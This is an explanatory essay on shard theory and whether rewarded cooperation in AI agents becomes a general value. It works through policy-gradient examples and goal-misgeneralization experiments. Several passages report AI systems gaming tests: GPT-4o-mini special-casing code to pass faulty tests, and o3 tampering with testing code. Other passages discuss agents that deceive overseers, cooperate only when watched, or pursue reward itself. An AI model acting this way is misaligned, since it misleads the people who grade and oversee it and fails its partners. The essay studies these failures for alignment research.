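# Shard theory on whether rewarded cooperation becomes a general value

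## What shard theory says about learned cooperation

Shard theory is a research programme about how agents that learn from reward, human or artificial, acquire their values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner began it in 2022, and its founding texts are the essays in the series *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022). Their central proposal is that reward leaves an agent with many learned influences on thought and action, called shards, rather than one goal. Each shard affects decisions most in situations like those in which reward formed it.

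Cooperation is an awkward case for shard theory. Suppose parents praise a girl whenever she shares her toys with her younger brother, and after some months she shares with him readily. She might not share her favourite toy with a child she has never met when no adult is in the room. The same uncertainty applies to an AI system whose developers reward it for splitting the gains with a partner in a game. If the learned tendency is tied to the brother or to the game, the parents and the developers have achieved less than they think.

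Shard theorists deliberately treat AI training and human learning within a lifetime together. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk, introduced shard theory there as a perspective on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to) that focuses on what the two have in common.

### How reward changes a learner

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a reward that depends on how things went. Training then uses the reward to change the system's policy, the learned rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In current AI systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units whose connection strengths are adjusted in training. The reward is only a number. It doesn't describe the behaviour that led to it, and the system need not want it or even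 notice it.

A reinforcement event is a moment when reward arrives and alters the learner. Udell (2022) explains in *Shard Theory: An Overview* that developers decide when these events occur, either by writing a simple program that gives out the rewards or by having human overseers do it. In people, on his account, circuits beneath the cortex give out the rewards, and the genome fixes how those circuits operate.

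Credit assignment determines which of a learner's computations a reward strengthens. Udell illustrates it with a baby who, more or less by accident, gets a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar activates the inborn reward circuitry, which singles out the computations that differ from those running a moment before and makes them more likely to run when the same inputs recur. One such computation might make the baby reach for a bright red disk in the middle of his visual field. The next time he sees a red lollipop, he is more likely to reach for it. If loud crying brought the lollipop close enough to see, the reward also strengthens the computation that produced the crying, and the two computations begin to form a chain.

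The rule in this story is a guess at one simple enough for the older parts of the brain to carry out. AI developers instead use explicit formulas. In policy-gradient methods, a common family, an action becomes more likely in proportion to how much better than expected it turned out. Neither procedure checks whether the learner acted for a good reason. A girl who shares because her brother looks sad receives the same praise as one who shares because her mother is watching.

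### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner give the example of a baby who learns to drink juice from a pouch. The taste of sugar triggers a reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the drink, and after enough repetitions the baby has a juice shard. They define a shard as a set of computations that formed through similar past reinforcement events and that influence decisions in particular contexts.

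Pope and Turner use "context" to mean the inputs inside the learner that trigger a shard, which need not match the scene outside. If the baby fails to recognise a juice pouch in plain view, the juice shard has nothing to respond to. A memory of juice may activate the shard even in an empty room. Udell concludes that no shard can be sensitive to a concept that the network does not represent anywhere. A shard's reach can therefore also change as the baby learns. At first the shard may respond only to one kind of bottle. Once the baby's world model includes juice, Pope and Turner expect the shard to attach to juice as that model represents it, rather than to a particular sensation or to the reward.

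Several shards are usually active at once, and shard theory says they "bid" for plans. When the juice shard is active, it influences the baby in ways that have previously made plans ending in juice more likely to be carried out. Bidding is a metaphor, and the shard need not do any planning of its own. If recalling a memory of drinking has tended to lead the baby to drink, then reward has strengthened that habit of recall. Reward can't have strengthened a manoeuvre that never occurred, so there is no reason to expect it from the shard. A baby with a juice shard and another shard built from playing with adults may waver between the juice pouch and an interesting face, which would look irrational in an agent with a single fixed goal. The theory doesn't specify what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has, or how a planner turns several bids into one action.

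### Cooperation as a learned response

Shard theory explains social conduct in much the same way as juice-seeking. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles. The smile activates the person's reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. This learning then influences the person's later decisions. Pope and Turner hold that people acquire "obedience- and cooperation-shards" through the same process, and that these, like all shards, influence decisions most in the situations where reward strengthened them. They use this idea to explain both obedience in Stanley Milgram's experiments and why a child drowning in front of us seems especially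 urgent.

Turner gives a more everyday example from his own life. He is more likely to make plans with his friends when he is already with them. Presumably he likes them just as much when he is at home, but fewer things there activate the relevant shard. Much cooperation may similarly be sincere but depend on a prompt.

After some readers of the 2022 essay took shards to be predictions of reward, a co-author replied that past rewards create a shard, but the shard does not usually predict further ones. Cake tempts him when he can see it because seeing it resembles the occasions on which he ate it. By the same reasoning, a person with a cooperation shard may go on helping a colleague long after anyone has stopped thanking her, at least until new experience weakens the habit. She may also fail to cooperate in an unfamiliar setting where cooperating would benefit her, because nothing there resembles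 the occasions on which she learned to do it.

### Who supplies the reward

In a long exchange under the essay, one reader doubted that any of this helps with AI. The reader argued that people develop cooperative shards because they live in a society whose members give them feedback they have to heed. An AI system would not be on an equal footing with the people around it, and the reader saw no reason to expect the process to carry over to more powerful beings.

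One reply was that developers choose what they train an AI system on, and "can simply choose to reinforce cooperative behavior". They control the system's rewards completely, so they are not weaker than it and have an advantage that no person has over another. Another reply questioned whether equality of power had anything to do with the mechanism. When other people's approval makes someone more considerate, the change comes from a reinforcement event in that person's brain, and the right kind of event would have the same effect whoever caused it. A further comment, supported by the rest of the exchange, added the correction that developers should want to reward the system for doing the right thing for the right reasons, which takes more than rewarding behaviour.

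These replies explain how a cooperative shard begins better than they explain how it lasts. Feedback from equals builds considerate habits in a child and keeps correcting the adult, who can never safely ignore everyone else. Developers can do both for an AI system as long as they control its rewards and can tell good conduct from bad. Another reader, writing about why people are so bad at faking good character, questioned the second condition. Humans have always been judged by people about as intelligent as they are. Training could try to recreate this for AI systems, but the judges would have to stay about as capable as the system, because the more capable it is, the more easily it can fake everything.

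The sceptical reader then asked whether reward would strengthen deception if a system earned it by making people wrongly believe that it had saved a life. A defender of the theory answered that this depends on which computation produced the claim. If the system made the claim because it expected approval, the reward strengthens approval-seeking ("bad news in a different way"). If it was repeating a pattern from earlier training, the reward strengthens that pattern. On this view, people can be deceived without the system having had a deceptive thought. The sceptic replied with the example of a programmer who voices a worry about a security flaw, alarms the users, suffers for it, and learns to keep quiet. The defender agreed that this was one factor pushing toward deception in that kind of situation but declined to generalize from it.

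Another participant pointed out that some people grow up in the same society as everyone else and become high-functioning sociopaths, so social feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Inborn rewards must also matter a great deal, and nobody knows exactly what they are. The commenter would not judge the theory until somebody specified those rewards. This is a fair demand, because developers could reinforce cooperation in many ways, and according to the theory the differences between them would matter.

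### Four things an agent might have learned

If developers train an AI system on a trading game with one partner and reward it whenever both sides share, it may share nearly every time by the end of training. At least four different results of training are consistent with that behavior.

A system rewarded for cooperating may have acquired context-bound values, with one shard for sharing in the training game and perhaps another, unconnected shard for dividing chores in a second training task. If the system then faces a stranger, or stakes a hundred times higher, neither shard may activate. Cooperation would then have no influence on the system's choice, even though the system had not turned against it. The bare statement of the theory most readily suggests this result, since shards activate most strongly in the contexts where reward strengthened them.

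The developers were hoping for general cooperativeness, a disposition to cooperate that holds across partners, tasks and stakes that training never included. Shard theory does not rule this out. The context that activates a shard is internal to the learner, so a shard triggered by an abstract concept, such as "someone here would gain from my help", could activate in situations that look nothing like the trading game. The learner would need to have that concept, and credit assignment would need to have made it the shard's trigger.

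The system may instead have learned something equally broad that merely went together with cooperation during training, such as winning approval, avoiding conflict or following instructions. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Such a system can pass for a cooperative one across a wide range of tests, until what wins approval no longer serves the partner's interests. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who reviewed shard theory in December 2022, gave a reason to take seriously the possibility that a system will pursue reward itself. He argued that as developers train systems on more kinds of task, fewer stand-ins for reward remain perfectly correlated with it, so training should favour systems that pursue reward directly.

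Finally, the system might become cooperative and later stop cooperating. Shards that pursue goals strategically might steer it away from situations that activate its cooperative shards, or it might examine its own habits and decide that sharing was only ever a rule of thumb. Early tests would correctly show that the system was cooperative at the time.

We cannot tell these four cases apart by watching the system share with its old partner. Testing it with a new partner would distinguish the context-bound case from the others, and testing it where nobody approves of helping would distinguish general cooperativeness from approval-seeking. Cooperation that will not last can be identified only over time or after the system has reflected a good deal. One agent may also show a mixture. The theory does not predict which will develop, and Udell comes close to conceding this when he discusses shards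 that settle on a common policy. The policy has to satisfy each shard inside that shard's own contexts, and what it does elsewhere is "completely undetermined".

### How firm the theory is

Chan's main complaint was that, as far as he could tell, "shard" had no very precise definition and there was no procedure for finding the shards in an agent from a description of it. He did not know how he would identify them in a neural network or in himself. This gap is serious for cooperation because, without such a procedure, nobody can tell whether an agent that cooperates in ten settings has ten narrow shards or one broad one, which is most of the difference between context-bound cooperation and general cooperativeness.

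The looseness also makes the theory hard to refute. Pope and Turner argued that it does rule some things out. For example, it explains why people are not timid around sunflowers, since no ordinary history of rewards would build a sunflower-timidity shard. A reader replied that one could easily invent such a history, because sunflowers resemble many other things that people have had feelings about. Claims about the girl and her toys have the same problem. Whether or not she shares with the stranger, one can explain the result afterward by deciding whether he resembled her brother. The theory makes a prediction only when someone says beforehand which situations count as similar for her.

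Some of the evidence that does bear on shard theory is unfavourable. Readers pointed out that rats starved of salt are drawn to cues for very salty water, and that a new mother tends her young at once although she has never done so before. A reply conceded that both facts count against a version of the theory that relies only on reward and learning a world model. In the second case, the mother cares for another without first having been rewarded for caring. Udell adds that the theory cannot readily explain why people seem to get better over a lifetime at working out which of their past actions were mistakes. In 2022 he thought the theory would probably not work out, though he considered its competitors relatively unsupported too.

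Turner stopped developing the theory on paper before settling its harder questions. He later wrote that he had felt burned out and misunderstood, and had not yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions empirically, including that real systems develop several situational shards at all. He turned to experiments, and reports that he then found evidence for that suspicion in a neural network trained to solve mazes without a partner.

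## What a reward strengthens when an agent cooperates

Shard theorists often summarize their account of learning by saying that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If this is right, each reward for sharing should make an agent more concerned for its partner if it shared out of concern, or more alert to watchers if it shared because someone was watching. For networks trained by policy gradients, we can check the claim by working through a small case by hand, because the training rule is explicit.

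### The update rule

In the simplest policy-gradient method, the agent acts and receives a reward. Training then changes the network's weights (its connection strengths) by this amount:

change in weights = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the action

In symbols, Δθ = α · A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s), where θ is the weights, π the policy, a the action and s the situation.

The learning rate, α, is a small positive number that developers choose to set the size of the step. The advantage, A, is how much better things turned out than the learner's estimate of what usually follows in that situation. It is positive when the outcome is better than the estimate, negative when it is worse, and zero when the two match. The gradient is a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability rises as that weight increases. Adding a positive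 multiple of this list to the weights therefore makes the action more likely. Because of the logarithm, an action the agent rarely takes gets a larger update than one it takes almost every time.

The update rule moves every weight that affects the action's probability in the direction that raises that probability, or lowers it if the advantage is negative. The rule has no term for the agent's reason for acting.

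### One rewarded act of cooperation

Suppose three computations are active when an agent decides whether to cooperate, and each has a weight that is positive if it makes cooperation more likely. The first detects that the partner needs help and has a weight of 1. The second detects what the agent would lose by helping and has a weight of −1. The third detects that the wall is blue and has a weight of 0. If each is active at strength 1, the weighted sum is 0, and the standard logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−sum), gives a 0.5 probability of cooperating.

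The agent happens to cooperate and is rewarded. The learning rate and the advantage are both 1. For a decision of this form, the gradient for each weight is its computation's activity times one minus the probability of cooperating, which here is 0.5. All three weights go up by 0.5. The last column adds a second rewarded cooperation with the same advantage.

| | Before | After one reward | After two |
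|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's weight | 1 | 1.5 | 1.68 |
| Bystander's weight | 0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Opponent's weight | −1 | −0.5 | −0.32 |
| Probability of cooperating | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The computation that opposed cooperating was as active as the one that supported it when the reward came, yet its influence fell. The computation that responds to the blue wall had no influence on the choice, but the update gave it some, so a blue wall now makes this agent a little more cooperative. A fourth computation that was inactive at the time would have kept its old weight, since zero activity gives a zero gradient. The update adds a push toward cooperating to every computation that was active, so a computation has to be active for its weight to change, but being active doesn't guarantee that its influence will grow.

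Punishment works similarly. If the agent had defected and done 1 worse than expected, all three weights, including the bystander, would have risen by the same 0.5. If it had cooperated and fully expected its reward, the advantage would have been zero and the weights would not have changed. An agent that has shared a thousand times and received the usual reward each time learns almost nothing from sharing again, whatever its motive.

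Real networks have many layers, and the update also changes the weights that produce the three activities. The slogan describes the changes to these weights more accurately. Training amplifies the supporter's activity because more of it would make cooperation more likely, and dampens the opponent's because more of it would make cooperation less likely. The first update doesn't change the bystander's activity, which had no influence when the agent acted, but once the bystander has a weight of 0.5, training begins to amplify its activity too.

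### What Turner withdrew

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) did much to popularize the slogan. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves grooves into an agent's thinking. In his example, the taste of pizza strengthens the thoughts that led someone to the pizza, such as that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see friends.

The first version of the essay claimed that policy gradients reinforce antecedent computations, those that ran before the reward. On 15 November 2022 Turner added a note that this "is not true in general" and rewrote the text. The corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and thereby shapes the agent's thinking. The worked example shows why a correction was needed, since the opponent also ran before the reward.

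The idea that an update depends on what the network already contains still holds. Turner gives the example of a person who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. One lesson can teach this person to run from large furry animals, because they already have the concepts. He also cites technical work suggesting that a network learns faster when the new learning is similar to what it has learned before. If an agent already represents its partner's needs, a few rewards can therefore link that representation to sharing. Without that representation, the same rewards have to link sharing to something else that happens to be active.

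### Two motives for one act

Suppose the active computations are concern for the partner and awareness of being watched, and both favour sharing. If they are equally active at every reinforcement event, the rule adds the same amount to each weight every time, so any initial difference between the weights stays the same.

One agent might finish training with a weight of 2 on each motive, being watched and concern for its partner, while a second finishes with 3 on being watched and 1 on concern. Both share about 98 per cent of the time in training, so the two can't be told apart by how often they share there. When nobody is watching, the first agent shares 88 per cent of the time and the second 73 per cent. When someone is watching but the partner's situation stirs no concern, the first shares 88 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent.

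In a deeper network the gap can also widen, because the activity of the motive with the larger weight is amplified faster. Geodesic, a group that studies the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning begins, describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. The paper uses a simplified learner, whose final solution can depend heavily on the strategies it happened to try first. Similarly, rewarding an act doesn't determine which kind of thinking produces it. If awareness of being watched has a head start, rewarding cooperation won't by itself remove it.

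Developers could reward the agent when its motives would lead to different actions. If it shares while believing itself unobserved, only concern for others is active, so the reward strengthens only that concern. But somebody or something has to observe an act to reward it, and a learner capable enough to have worked this out may be aware of being watched at nearly every reinforcement event.

### Rewarding the right act with the wrong reasoning

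A language model acts by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. When a single reward arrives at the end, the same advantage multiplies every term, including those for the reasoning many models write out before they answer. If a model writes a paragraph about how it might cheat its partner, then decides against it and cooperates, a reward for the cooperation also makes that paragraph more likely.

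In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) report a relevant experiment, though it involved programming rather than cooperation. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by hacking, which here means writing a special case into the program to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required. They also instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, since otherwise it would get no reward. Under that instruction, it hacked 28 per cent of the time, as judged by another language model.

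The researchers then built a training set with no hacks. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and filtered out any hacks that remained. Azarbal read many of the samples herself and removed two or three special-cased solutions the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original instruction in place, and another on the same responses with the instruction deleted, so that it learned to produce them unprompted.

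They tested both copies on new problems of the same type. The copy trained with the instruction hacked less than before, as one would expect after training only on honest solutions. The copy trained without the instruction hacked significantly more than the original model.

The researchers favour an explanation based on the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. Half of the written reasoning mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the model wrote that it could add a workaround for the faulty tests but would write the correct logic first, which it did. But of ten responses drawn at random, seven looked innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

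Another possible explanation was subliminal learning, in which models built on the same base pass traits to one another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. To check for it, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a great deal to begin with. In every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Subliminal learning alone can't explain that difference, although it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

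The experiment trained the model to imitate selected responses, with no live reward. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because imitating the selected responses and ignoring the rest amounts to a policy-gradient update with an advantage of 1 for the selected responses and 0 for the others. Deleting the instruction is a bigger departure, and the researchers do not think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today. They confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Several readers asked for a run trained on the answers with the reasoning removed, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible for the effect, but the researchers did not do one. A reader commenting on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* added that filtering had removed every hack from training but not from testing, so the two also differed in that way.

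Turner counted the result as a win for the idea that reward reinforces previous computations, which is close to the wording he had withdrawn three years earlier. A commenter pointed out that this wording combines two claims. When a model reaches a right answer through a line of written reasoning, training clearly makes that reasoning more common. It is less certain that training strengthens the internal computations that produced the answer, because the gradient points toward whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that could be a different computation. The experiment tests the first claim. Others doubted that shard theory deserved the credit, since researchers had worried well before 2022 about systems that earn reward for the wrong reasons.

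Even the weaker claim matters for cooperation. A grader who checks only whether the model shared will reward open-handed sharing and sharing after a long look at the alternatives equally, and some of what the second teaches is the long look. (Developers have tried the reverse of the deleted instruction, asking for the bad conduct during training so that it stays tied to the request, a technique called inoculation prompting.)

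### Whether the agent comes to pursue reward itself

A more radical alternative to motives such as wanting to look good is that the agent ends up caring about the reward itself and treats cooperation as the current way to get it. *Reward is not the optimization target* mainly argues against expecting this. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the trading game, such an agent would rather have the reward recorded with no trade made than make a trade that benefits its partner but earns no reward.

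Turner argues that what a reward strengthens depends on what the agent was thinking when it was rewarded. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the can. The robot's computations at those moments concern trash, so the rewards build up trash-related habits. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but no past reward has given it a reason to act on that fact. Turner sees no reason to single out the possibility that an early agent thinks about reward and has that thought reinforced, since it might equally think about the blue wall of the room it trained in.

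He thinks the textbook theorems that a learner must arrive at the policy with the most reward don't settle the matter, because they assume the learner tries everything. If they held for people, everyone would eventually travel to the far side of the world if a sufficiently rewarding drug were there.

The main objection is that training selects for high reward, and a capable enough agent will get the most reward by aiming for it. Turner answers that selecting for something doesn't generally produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people don't devote their lives to having as many descendants as possible. Also, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. By the same reasoning, when reward follows every act of sharing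 and nothing else, training equally favours agents that want to share and agents that want reward.

This answer works for one task but weakens as tasks are added because, as Chan argued, broader training leaves fewer workable stand-ins for reward. Seeking red objects, for example, stops working once some goals are green. *Physics of RL* (2026) puts the argument into a toy mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to win out. With enough variety, such reasoning dominates by the end even if it is very rare at the start. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that this holds only if what an agent learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over to others.

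The three-computation example suggests why variety would have this effect. A thought like "what earns reward here?" can be active in every task, so every rewarded success can strengthen it, while a habit of splitting the gains with one partner is strengthened only in the trading game. If all the tasks involved partners, a general concern for partners would be strengthened as often as the thought about reward. But developers also reward models for proving theorems and fixing code, where there may be nobody to be concerned about. Turner made part of this argument in 2022, when he wrote that a broad curriculum might strengthen reward-directed thinking through many tasks at once, though he added that it would also strengthen any other motive that produced the same decisions.

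Critics also object that Turner's argument covers only one family of methods. In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly after each outcome. A model-based agent predicts the result of each possible action and chooses the action with the best one. If it scores results by predicted reward, it is built to pursue reward.

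The critics also argue that the thesis fails even with this restriction, because a model-free method can produce a network that tracks reward. Their example is a choice between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so if the reward moves to the right lever after training. A network with memory can be trained by the same method on a history in which the reward switches levers from time to time. After a switch, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and changes to the other, even though its weights are now frozen. A network trained in this way on partners who come and go might learn to cooperate for exactly as long as cooperation is rewarded.

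I don't think the lever case shows that such a network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The whole task there is to get the payoff, so we can't tell which the network would choose if it couldn't both do the task and get the payoff. The case does show that a policy-gradient method can produce a network that is more responsive to incentives than a bundle of fixed habits, which makes a record of cooperation less reassuring.

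How much of this applies to today's language models is unsettled. Developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, which fall within the scope of Turner's note. But the models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, which includes many thoughts about reward, approval and being graded, as well as generosity. Unlike the robot, they have therefore already learned many concepts when they receive their first rewards. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse how pretraining affects his argument.

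By 2025 models were exploiting flawed tests often enough that many people thought his thesis had been refuted. Turner (2025) replied that December in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He admitted that he had nearly agreed and had drafted a partial retraction, but then remembered that his essay was not about specification gaming, which is satisfying the literal terms of a task without doing what was intended. A model that games a test may want to pass the test and have no interest in the reward signal. A commenter on the reply placed o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, somewhere in between. It seemed to want to "solve the task" in a sense that allowed tampering with the testing code, which was closer to wanting reward than to wanting what its users intended. But the commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it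 could, or that it wanted to solve tasks in this way outside certain kinds of coding.

Turner's distinction seems right to me, but it offers a partner little reassurance. An agent that wants whatever the grader counts as cooperation will let its partner down wherever the grader is wrong, even if the agent doesn't care about the reward itself.

### When cooperation is only a means

Developers usually want agents to cooperate in order to achieve something else, such as a finished repair. If they reward the cooperation as well, they may get a lot of cooperation and no repair. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example in which even a small reward for the means can cause this kind of failure. The example doesn't involve partners, but it could easily be extended to include them.

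Suppose two agents maintain a machine. Most of the time they wait, which earns a reward of 0. Each period has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault, and when one occurs they confer, which earns −1. After conferring, they can either repair the machine, which earns 100 and returns them to waiting, or keep conferring. If they repair every fault promptly, a full cycle lasts about 102 periods and earns 99, or about 0.97 per period. If they confer forever, they earn −1 per period, the worst possible result.

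If the developers, who know that conferring leads to repairs, score it at 5 instead of −1, prompt repair averages about 1.03 per period and endless conferring averages 5. Endless conferring is then the best policy by the mistaken score, although it is the worst by the true one. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this result for their example. They say a reward function conflates reward with value when it mixes the true reward of a state with the future reward that state leads to. For any given degree of conflation, the policy that maximizes the mistaken reward stays at the intermediate step forever if the final goal is worth enough and comes up rarely enough.

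Developers can easily make this mistake when they learn a reward function from people's choices, as they commonly do. A person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The usual method assumes that the choice reflects only what happened within the clips, but people also consider the situation in which each clip ends. A clip that ends with two agents conferring looks promising, so the person picks it, and the method learns a reward for conferring itself. Marklund and colleagues show that when people judge single steps, and there is unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant, with no separate term for the true reward. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the state values.

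These theorems concern policies that maximize the learned reward, and on Turner's account training need not produce an agent that tries to maximize it. But a mistaken reward can still reinforce the wrong behavior in agents that don't want reward. When the two maintenance agents first happen to linger, the mistaken score is higher than they had learned to expect, so the advantage is positive and lingering becomes more likely. Marklund and colleagues recall a similar case, in which an agent was trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder and fetch a key. It climbed to the top rung, where the learned reward was high, and stayed there.

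Their hypothetical AI therapist is closer to cooperation. In treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system rewarded for each short success could keep arranging one-minute successes indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. A provider who noticed would fix that case, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step.

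Rewards that developers write by hand have a known remedy. Marklund and colleagues cite 1999 work by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on bonuses that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Such a bonus adds reward when the agent's prospects improve and subtracts it when they worsen, so the agent gets no bonus when they stay the same. To use it for cooperation, developers must say which parts of cooperating they value for themselves and which only for what they bring, and a reward function learned from people's choices blurs that distinction. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real settings. They leave a general result to later work.

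## What decides how widely a learned cooperative tendency applies

Suppose developers train an agent on one trading game, and the instructions for every round contain the words "joint venture". The game is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. By the end of training, the agent cooperates almost every time, but it may be responding to either the dilemma or the words "joint venture".

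Both rules choose the same action in every round the agent has played, so both earn the same reward, and more rounds like these wouldn't favor either one. They choose different actions only when the agent meets a dilemma without the words, or the words without a dilemma. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Many different rules fit the training data equally well, so something other than the data must determine which one the network learns.

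*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

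That result ruled out "get the coin" but left at least two other candidates, "go right" and "go to the wall". To distinguish between them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to go right. But its critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. Two components of the agent had learned different stand-ins for the coin from the same rewards.

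Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a stand-in instead of the intended goal when the stand-in is easier to learn or turns up more often. The words "joint venture" are easier to learn because they appear directly in the instructions, whereas recognising a social dilemma requires working out what each party would gain from each choice.

### A worked example

A toy linear model shows how the balance can tip. It describes the agent's tendency to cooperate in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of not cooperating. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, −3 means a probability of 0.05, and +4 means 0.98. The model is:

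log-odds = −3 + (general weight × 1) + (cue weight × strength of the cue's signal)

The −3 is a fixed bias against cooperating. The general weight applies to the feature "this is a social dilemma", and the cue weight applies to whatever marks the current context, such as the words "joint venture". Both weights start at zero, and each reward raises each weight in proportion to how active its feature is, as in the policy-gradient update. Training stops when the log-odds reach +4, so the two features together must contribute 7.

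With one training context and a cue of strength 1, both features are equally active in every round, so each weight ends at 3.5. Without the cue, the log-odds are −3 + 3.5 = 0.5, and the agent cooperates with probability 0.62.

Now suppose training uses nine equally frequent contexts, each with its own cue. The dilemma feature is active in every round and each cue in one round of nine, so the general weight grows nine times as fast as any cue weight. The general weight ends at 6.3 and each cue weight at 0.7. In a new context with none of the old cues, the probability of cooperating is 0.96.

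When the agent trains in a single context whose cue signal is three times as strong as the general signal, the cue weight grows three times as fast as the general weight. That weight is also multiplied by a signal three times as large, so the cue contributes nine times as much to the decision. The general weight reaches only 0.7, and the agent cooperates with probability 0.09 in a dilemma without the cue. When the cue appears without a dilemma, the agent still makes the cooperative move with probability 0.96.

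In all these cases the general weight is 7n/(n + s²), where n is the number of contexts and s is the strength of each cue. With cues of strength 3, it takes nine contexts to reach a general weight of 3.5, the same as with one context and a cue of strength 1.

| Training | General weight | Cooperation without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| One context | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Nine contexts, each with its own cue | 6.3 | 0.96 |
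| One context, cue three times as strong | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Nine contexts, each cue three times as strong | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Nine contexts, with a supervisor present in all of them | 3.3 | 0.58 |

The last row adds a feature that the developers forgot to vary. A supervisor watches every round, so the feature "someone is watching" is active as often as the dilemma feature and gains the same weight. When the agent meets an unfamiliar dilemma with nobody watching, its tendency to cooperate is weaker after training in nine contexts than it was after training in a single context in the first row.

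The model is much simpler than a real network. Its features are fixed in advance, while a real network builds its features as it trains and can learn combinations, such as cooperating only when the dilemma and the cue appear together. If the −3 could change, training would also shift part of the 7 into a bias toward cooperating whether or not there is a dilemma. The numbers illustrate the direction of each factor's effect but don't predict how any actual agent will behave.

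### Variety has to separate the goal from its stand-ins

If some training rounds had lacked the cue, and training had continued until the agent reached +4 in those rounds too, the general weight would have had to supply all 7. Several groups have used mazes instead of social dilemmas to test how many such rounds a network needs.

In the best-known of these experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The walls had varied from maze to maze during training, but this variety never separated the cheese from the corner. The supervisor in the worked example creates the same problem.

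The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a region in that corner, and widened the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. The wider the region, the better the agents did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, agents kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably held it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined fifteen of these networks, each trained on 100,000 mazes. The two with the smallest regions, a single square and a two-by-two block, never pursued cheese outside the top-right five-by-five area.

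Less variation in training made a difference in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent ran past it far less often, and randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for the threshold in three maze games of their own. They varied the share of "distinguishing" levels, where the agent gets less reward if it pursues the stand-in, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents needed about 10 per cent of such levels to learn to seek the cheese when the stand-in was the corner, and about the same share in a game that rewarded opening chests, where the stand-in was collecting keys. When the stand-in was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 per cent was enough. So no single percentage will work for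 cooperation, and a developer would have to find the threshold for each stand-in.

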